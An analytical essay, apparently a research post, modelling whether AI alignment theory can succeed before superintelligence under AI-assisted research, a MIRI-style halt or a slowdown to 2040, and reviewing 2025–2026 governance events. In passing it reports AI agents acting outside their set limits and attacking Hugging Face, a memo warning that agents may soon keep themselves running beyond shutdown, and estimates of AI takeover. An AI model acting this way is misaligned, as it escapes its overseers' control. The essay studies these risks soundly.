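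The same AI systems that help with theory also help companies build more powerful AI. The earlier model needs only a small change to include this. If AI makes theoretical research $a$ times as fast and AI development $c$ times as fast, theorists have $T/c$ years in which to do $a$ years of work per year. The chance of success becomes

$$P = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\ln\!\big(\tfrac{a}{c}\cdot\tfrac{T}{m}\big)}{\sigma}\right)$$

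The chance that theory matures in time depends only on how fast research moves relative to how fast the deadline approaches. If the deadline was ten years away and both become ten times as fast, ten years of research fit into the one year that remains, so the chance of success is unchanged.

It is hard to say whether $a$ or $c$ is larger. Theory has the advantage of needing little equipment, while AI development needs chips, electricity and long training runs, which software can't speed up much. But Bowkis and colleagues point out that capabilities work is mostly crisp, because a developer can train a model, measure it and try again. Alignment contains more of the fuzzy work that AI systems do badly.

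The fuzzy part limits $a$ severely. If AI speeds up a share $f$ of theoretical work tenfold and leaves the rest alone, the whole goes faster by a factor of

$$a = \frac{1}{(1-f) + f/10}$$

With half the work sped up, theory as a whole advances only 1.8 times as fast. Even infinitely fast proofs would raise that to just twice the old pace, because people would still have to do the other half of the work at their usual speed. The table shows the chance that theory is ready in time if AI development continues at its present speed, which leaves ten years, and if that speed doubles, which leaves five.

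| Share of theory that AI speeds up tenfold | Overall speed of theory | Median 20 years: 10 years left | Median 20 years: 5 years left | Median 200 years: 10 years left | Median 200 years: 5 years left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 24% | 8% | 0.14% | 0.01% |
| Half | 1.8 | 46% | 22% | 0.8% | 0.1% |
| Four fifths | 3.6 | 72% | 45% | 4% | 0.8% |
| All | 10 | 95% | 82% | 24% | 8% |

If AI can speed up only half of theory and also doubles the pace of AI development, theorists end up slightly worse off than if AI had helped nobody, with a 22% chance instead of 24% at a median of 20 years. If AI can speed up four fifths of the work, they end up much better off. A good part of the disagreement between the hopeful and the pessimistic therefore depends on how much of alignment theory is proof and how much is finding the right thing to prove. Nobody has measured this, and it probably differs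 a great deal between subjects. The share that is proof may be low in agent foundations, where Demski and Garrabrant's survey mostly lists things that people don't yet know how to state.

If someone expects theory to take 200 years of work, AI has to do nearly all of it before the forecast changes much. That person could reasonably still believe that theory will be late even after AI systems settle famous conjectures. But the belief now warrants less confidence, because the rate of progress is uncertain by a factor of ten, whereas before the main uncertainty was how many years the work would take at the present rate.

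Research on automation could also bring the deadline closer, since a system that does good alignment research is close to being able to do good AI research. Gillen worried about this before joining Resolution. His best guess is that Resolution will use existing AI and avoid work that would improve AI in general. He doesn't know how much AI will help his own team, but he thinks it is worth trying.

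If governments halted the development of more powerful AI but let people keep using existing systems, theorists would keep their tools and the deadline would stop approaching. If the median time for theory to mature is 200 years, a 30-year halt without AI help gives a 5.4% chance of success. The chance would rise to 16% if existing systems could speed up half of the work tenfold, and to 37% if they could do so for four fifths of it. AI help is therefore another reason for a pessimist to want a halt. Gillen, who is paid to do theory, generally prioritizes delaying or stopping the race over technical safety work.

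## 2025 and 2026: whether slowing AI has proved more achievable

The case for putting governance ahead of theory assumes that slowing AI has the better chance of working. By December 2026, that assumption had become easier to believe. Members of the US Congress had proposed a ban on superintelligence, leaders of AI companies had asked for a slower pace, and the United States and China had agreed to discuss the dangers. But neither country had legally limited how powerful an AI system companies may build, and AI development was speeding up.

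### What MIRI did with its money

Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. It reached number seven on the New York Times nonfiction list, and their interviews drew millions of views. MIRI (2025) reported that several members of Congress had said the book affected their thinking, but thought it too early to judge its impact with confidence. The book cost far more to produce and promote than it earned.

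About seven people at MIRI now worked on communications, counting the two writers. The technical governance team wrote draft treaties and advised officials. MIRI's median projection for its 2026 budget was $8 million, with about $3.2 million for outreach, $2.6 million for operations and $2.3 million for research. Most of the research money was for governance, though MIRI still supported what it called "a small amount of in-house technical alignment research".

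MIRI's small alignment budget in 2026 reflects its priorities more than a shortage of money. Its December 2025 fundraiser brought in $3.4 million including matching funds, short of the $6 million target. But MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) then reported $2.9 million from an anonymous donor and $10 million from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Together these sums would cover about two years of projected spending, and MIRI's reserves roughly tripled.

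In 2026 MIRI started AI StopWatch, a daily news commentary, and published an article in The Hill urging the American government to lead a worldwide halt. Its governance researchers prepared six papers for a workshop at a machine learning conference. The posts on MIRI's blog that autumn were also about policy or persuasion. One, by Aaron Scher of the governance team and endorsed by Bourgon, Soares and Yudkowsky, was about the danger of extinction. Another collected statements by Chinese officials who favoured cooperation on AI. A memo from about November warned that AI agents would probably soon be able to keep themselves running, so nobody could count on being able to shut them down.

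In its 2024 communications strategy, MIRI set out to "shatter" the Overton window, the range of political opinions that people can voice without seeming extreme. A bill to ban superintelligence is some evidence that the window has moved. MIRI's more modest request was for an off switch that governments could use later, but governments have not built one.

### How the draft agreement would work

The governance team published its most detailed proposal in November 2025. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose a coalition led by the United States and China, with as many other countries as possible. They estimate that an American pause alone would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up. A pause by both countries, without enforcement elsewhere, would probably gain a couple of years.

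The agreement would prohibit training a model with more than $10^{24}$ arithmetic operations, and would require approval and monitoring for training runs between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$. Some companies have already passed the upper limit. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times that many operations. People could keep using existing models, and developers could still build specialised systems such as self-driving cars.

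Inspectors could check compliance with these limits because training a leading model takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips. Intelligence agencies and police would find the existing chips, and officials would track new ones as they were made. Outside monitored buildings, nobody could keep more computing power than sixteen H100s provide. These widely used Nvidia chips cost about $500,000 for sixteen in 2025. Inside, inspectors would check whether the chips were running old models or training new ones.

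These controls would gradually stop working if people kept finding better ways to train AI. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed to reach a given level of ability fall by a factor of three each year. Sixteen H100s running at about half their top speed would take about four years to perform $10^{24}$ operations. After four years of such progress, the same chips could train an equally capable model in under three weeks. A single discovery, the transformer network design behind today's language models, may have cut the operations needed by a factor of seven.

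The coalition would therefore also restrict research that could improve AI algorithms or make violations harder to detect. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do such research. Governments would watch for forbidden work through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence gathering. If a country broke the rules, the others would start with diplomacy and sanctions and could then use stronger means to disrupt its project.

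The halt would have no fixed end date. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting it once alignment researchers have solved problems successfully for years and agree on methods that work for superintelligence. Governments would also need controls on misuse and a single, internationally monitored project to build the system. Scher and colleagues expect this could take decades. They think even a 10% risk of extinction would justify a halt, so the proposal doesn't depend on alignment being almost hopeless.

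The length of the halt does depend on how hard alignment is. They think a five-year pause might greatly reduce the risk but might also be too short. In the earlier model with ten years left, adding five years raises theory's chance of being ready from 24% to 39% if the median time it needs is 20 years, but only from 0.14% to 0.5% if the median is 200 years.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments don't yet have the political will for any of this, and that a country might secretly build superintelligence anyway. They also describe a staged version that starts with measures to build trust between countries.

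### Whether theorists could work during the halt

Alignment research would have to continue in some form, because the halt ends only when the research succeeds. Theorists working on paper need no large computer and would have existing AI models to help. Experiments on small models, like the half-hour training runs by Chen and colleagues, use far less than $10^{22}$ operations, so they would fall below the monitoring limit if the rules counted only the new training.

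But a theory of how minds work can also help people build them, as Soares and Fallenstein admitted in 2014. Scher and colleagues worry about methods outside deep learning that might need much less computing power, and would extend the restrictions to any that seemed likely to lead to superintelligence. MIRI's 2017 research programme looked for such a method, a more understandable replacement for gradient descent. If it had come close to succeeding under these restrictions, inspectors would have had good reason to stop it.

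Resolution's plan could conflict with a different rule because it involves changing how developers train networks. Under the draft, inspectors would check that medium-sized training runs used only approved methods, and would treat a new algorithm as evidence of forbidden research. Theorists would need an exception for safety work, and somebody would have to judge which new methods qualified.

Such rules could offset much of the time gained from a halt. If theory needs a median of 200 years at the full rate of research, its chance of being ready with a 30-year halt would be 5.4%. Halving the rate during the halt would lower that chance to 1.9%, removing about two-thirds of the benefit to theory.

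The conditions for ending the halt are also hard to meet while nobody may build more capable systems. Researchers could succeed repeatedly on today's models and still not know whether their methods work on a superintelligence. A good theory might justify confidence where experiments can't. But the officials who decide when to lift the halt would have to recognise one, and Soares doubted that regulators could tell when it was safe to resume.

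Scher and colleagues considered leaving alignment research to AI systems during a short pause. They think it might work if companies acted far more cautiously than they do now, but they call relying on it an irresponsible gamble. Early systems might be too weak to solve the problem, and stronger ones would be more dangerous to build.

### Companies ask for a slower pace

In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development, so that society and alignment research could keep up. In July, founders and chief scientists of leading AI companies were among those who signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter asking the American government to support an international effort to develop ways to slow automated AI research. The signatories wanted the ability to slow down later, which is closer to MIRI's off switch than to a halt.

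Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slower pace in September. In the sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), he argues that AI doesn't have a fixed chance of causing disaster, and that the risk depends heavily on how people build it and how societies govern it. Someone who accepts this argument has a reason to want more time and better safeguards, but less reason to want a halt lasting decades.

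According to Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says*, Anthropic delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It will also wait 14 days before using each new advanced model to help build the next. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, wants a waiting period of 60 to 90 days. OpenAI paused some of its training in August and September after its agents acted outside the limits set for them.

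Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training schedule or can check when training begins. The company had already told prospective investors in October that it was delaying a model by more than a month. The blogger accepts that some delay probably happened, since false statements to investors carry legal risk. But Anthropic kept releasing products, including two new models ten days before its shares began trading.

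Even if every company had waited six weeks, theorists would have gained little. In the model with ten years left, the extra time raises the chance of success by less than 0.4 percentage points if the median time to success is 20 years, and by less than 0.01 points if it is 200. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. A company that works at double speed for 46 weeks and stops for six still makes as much progress in that year as it used to make in almost 1.8 years.

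The 14-day rule stops Anthropic from using a new model to make future models more capable, but allows work on alignment and security to start at once. For two weeks, the best tools help safety researchers but not their colleagues in AI development. This could improve the ratio of safety work to AI development, which mattered most in Wei Dai's 2013 example and which most delays leave unchanged. A 90-day version with the same exemption could improve the ratio much more, but only if someone outside the company decided what counts as safety work.

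### Governments talk

On 23 September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed the most ambitious legislation so far. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that the bill would permanently ban superintelligence. It would also pause the most advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules, with penalties of up to 20 years in prison. Several employees of leading AI companies supported the bill. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that British lawmakers also had a bill to ban superintelligence.

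The American bill had little chance in a Congress controlled by Republicans, but the Democrats won a majority in November. Representative Yassamin Ansari wanted the pause and the ban at the top of their agenda, according to The News' *Democrats propose AI training permits with up to 20 years in prison*, though it was unclear whether more moderate Democrats would agree. Sanders said in December that he would reintroduce the bill in January, as TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* reports.

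President Donald Trump could veto it. In November he said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" superintelligence, his preferred name for AI, though he also thought people had to watch it carefully. In September he and the heads of six technology companies had signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors, but the accord is voluntary and not legally binding.

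Even if the bill passed, it would bind only one of the countries that MIRI thinks must stop. The six months that Scher and colleagues estimate for an American pause would add about 1.5 percentage points to theory's chance at a median of 20 years. MIRI hopes that humanity will eventually build superintelligence safely, which a permanent ban would rule out. Under a permanent worldwide ban, alignment theory would matter mainly as insurance in case the ban failed.

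The American and Chinese governments came closer to the first stage of MIRI's plan. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which announce a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about incidents. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that the next meeting was due by November. Trump met Xi Jinping in China that month, and the American treasury secretary said they had agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement included this agreement.

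Arms control has often started with talks and ways of avoiding misunderstandings, and Scher and colleagues planned for that. But governments can also talk for decades without giving anything up. So far neither country has agreed to train smaller models or to let the other inspect its chips, the draft agreement's main requirements.

### Who caused the change

In the autumn MIRI itself linked the global conversation about AI to the resignation of the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon, calls for a slowdown by company leaders and over a thousand employees, and a series of incidents with rogue AI. The most serious incident was in July, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Calls for legal limits became much more common over the next few months, which suggests that the incidents had a large effect, though earlier arguments may have shaped how people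 understood them.

Some influential people were worried about AI before the July attack. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported in late 2025 that 50,000 people had signed an open letter for a moratorium on superintelligence. In April 2026, Sanders hosted a discussion of AI's threat to humanity's existence and the need for international cooperation. In June, Anthropic called for an option to pause.

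MIRI can't claim all the credit for them either. Hinton, Bengio and many others had been giving similar warnings for years, and several groups were campaigning for limits. The best evidence of MIRI's own influence is the praise the book received from members of Congress, but only MIRI has reported that praise, and it doesn't say whether the book led any of them to change a vote or a bill.

*MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* acknowledges that it can't offer comparisons to help outsiders judge MIRI's future projects, because MIRI plans to try new things. Donors to advocacy therefore face much the same difficulty as donors to theory. They can see what the organisation produced, but have to guess how much it changed the chance of a good outcome.

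Warning events make the guess harder. Governments may ignore even a brilliant campaign if nothing alarming happens, and they may act without one if a disaster is bad enough. Advocacy matters most when officials are worried but undecided, much as extra theoretical research matters most when it is unclear whether the theory will be ready in time. The draft agreement could be the ready-made plan that MIRI wanted politicians to have after a survivable disaster, but its value then depends heavily on when the disaster comes and how bad it is. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026), Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, urges governments to act before there is another warning.

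The record should still change how people estimate the chance of a halt. Suppose someone gave it 1% in 2023, and thinks the events since then were four times as likely in a world that will eventually stop as in one that won't. Their estimate should rise to about 4%. (Both numbers are invented.)

AI can now help with some theoretical work, but if AI development everywhere is twice as fast, as METR found at Anthropic, theory's deadline also comes sooner. In the earlier model, help with half of the work doesn't quite make up for the lost time. Someone who expects theory to take 200 years therefore has more reason than in 2023 to prefer slowing AI, partly because of politics and partly because AI is advancing faster. Someone who expects it to take 20 years has much less reason to give up on theory, because its chance of success has hardly changed.

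### A slowdown until 2040

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI, proposed a plan that falls between a waiting period and MIRI's halt. The plan, described in Axios' *First look*, would delay superintelligence until 2040. Six people wrote it, including Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI, and Thomas Larsen. The United States and China would agree to a slowdown that each could verify, and companies in several countries would develop more capable systems gradually over perhaps a decade. Kokotajlo wants the companies to publish "everything but the model weights", the numbers that make up a trained network, so that outsiders can check their work.

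This would address the complaint that nobody can verify Anthropic's delay. Theorists would also learn how leading companies train their systems, which might help them prove things about real networks. But publishing algorithms would help other developers catch up. MIRI's draft would instead restrict research into algorithms, because each improvement makes the limits on chips less effective. Both plans need inspectors whom rival governments trust.

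The table shows how much doubling the rate of theoretical work would add to its chance of being ready in time. It compares the AI Futures plan and a 30-year halt with no slowdown, in which case superintelligence is assumed to arrive in 2030, four years away.

| Median work needed | Superintelligence in 2030 | Slowdown until 2040 | 30-year halt, until 2060 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 13 points | 27 points | 19 points |
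| 50 years | 3 points | 18 points | 27 points |
| 200 years | 0.06 points | 2 points | 10 points |

The slowdown raises the value of more theory in every row, because four years leaves so little time for it. It helps most where the theory needs a few decades of work. Someone who expects the theory to take 50 years would have little reason to fund it if superintelligence were coming in 2030, but a strong reason if superintelligence were coming in 2040. If the theory needs 200 years, it is still unlikely to succeed under the AI Futures plan, and only the longer halt makes extra work worth much.

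The table leaves out help from AI systems, which could favour the slowdown. Under MIRI's halt, theorists would be limited to the models that exist when it begins, while under a slowdown they would get better ones. If AI sped up four-fifths of their work tenfold, doubling the rate before 2040 would add about 16 points even at a median of 200 years. Those better models would also bring superintelligence closer unless governments enforced the agreed pace.

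A slowdown until 2040 would only postpone the deadline for alignment theory. MIRI's draft would keep the halt in place until people had solved alignment, so a theory that took sixty years could still be in time if the agreement lasted that long. The AI Futures plan may be easier for governments to accept, since it lets companies continue. AI Futures still expects people to be hard to persuade, but Kokotajlo thinks it is worth recommending what would be good even to people who probably won't listen.

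In 2022, Paul Christiano thought nobody yet knew how hard alignment was. Christiano and Wiblin (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, put the chance of an AI takeover at about 50% if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can. Christiano now thinks developers should probably slow down. He also does theoretical research himself as head of the Alignment Research Center, which is working on a theoretical backup in case today's alignment methods fail completely. At even odds, a little extra time or a partly finished theory could plausibly decide the outcome, so he has good reason to work for both.
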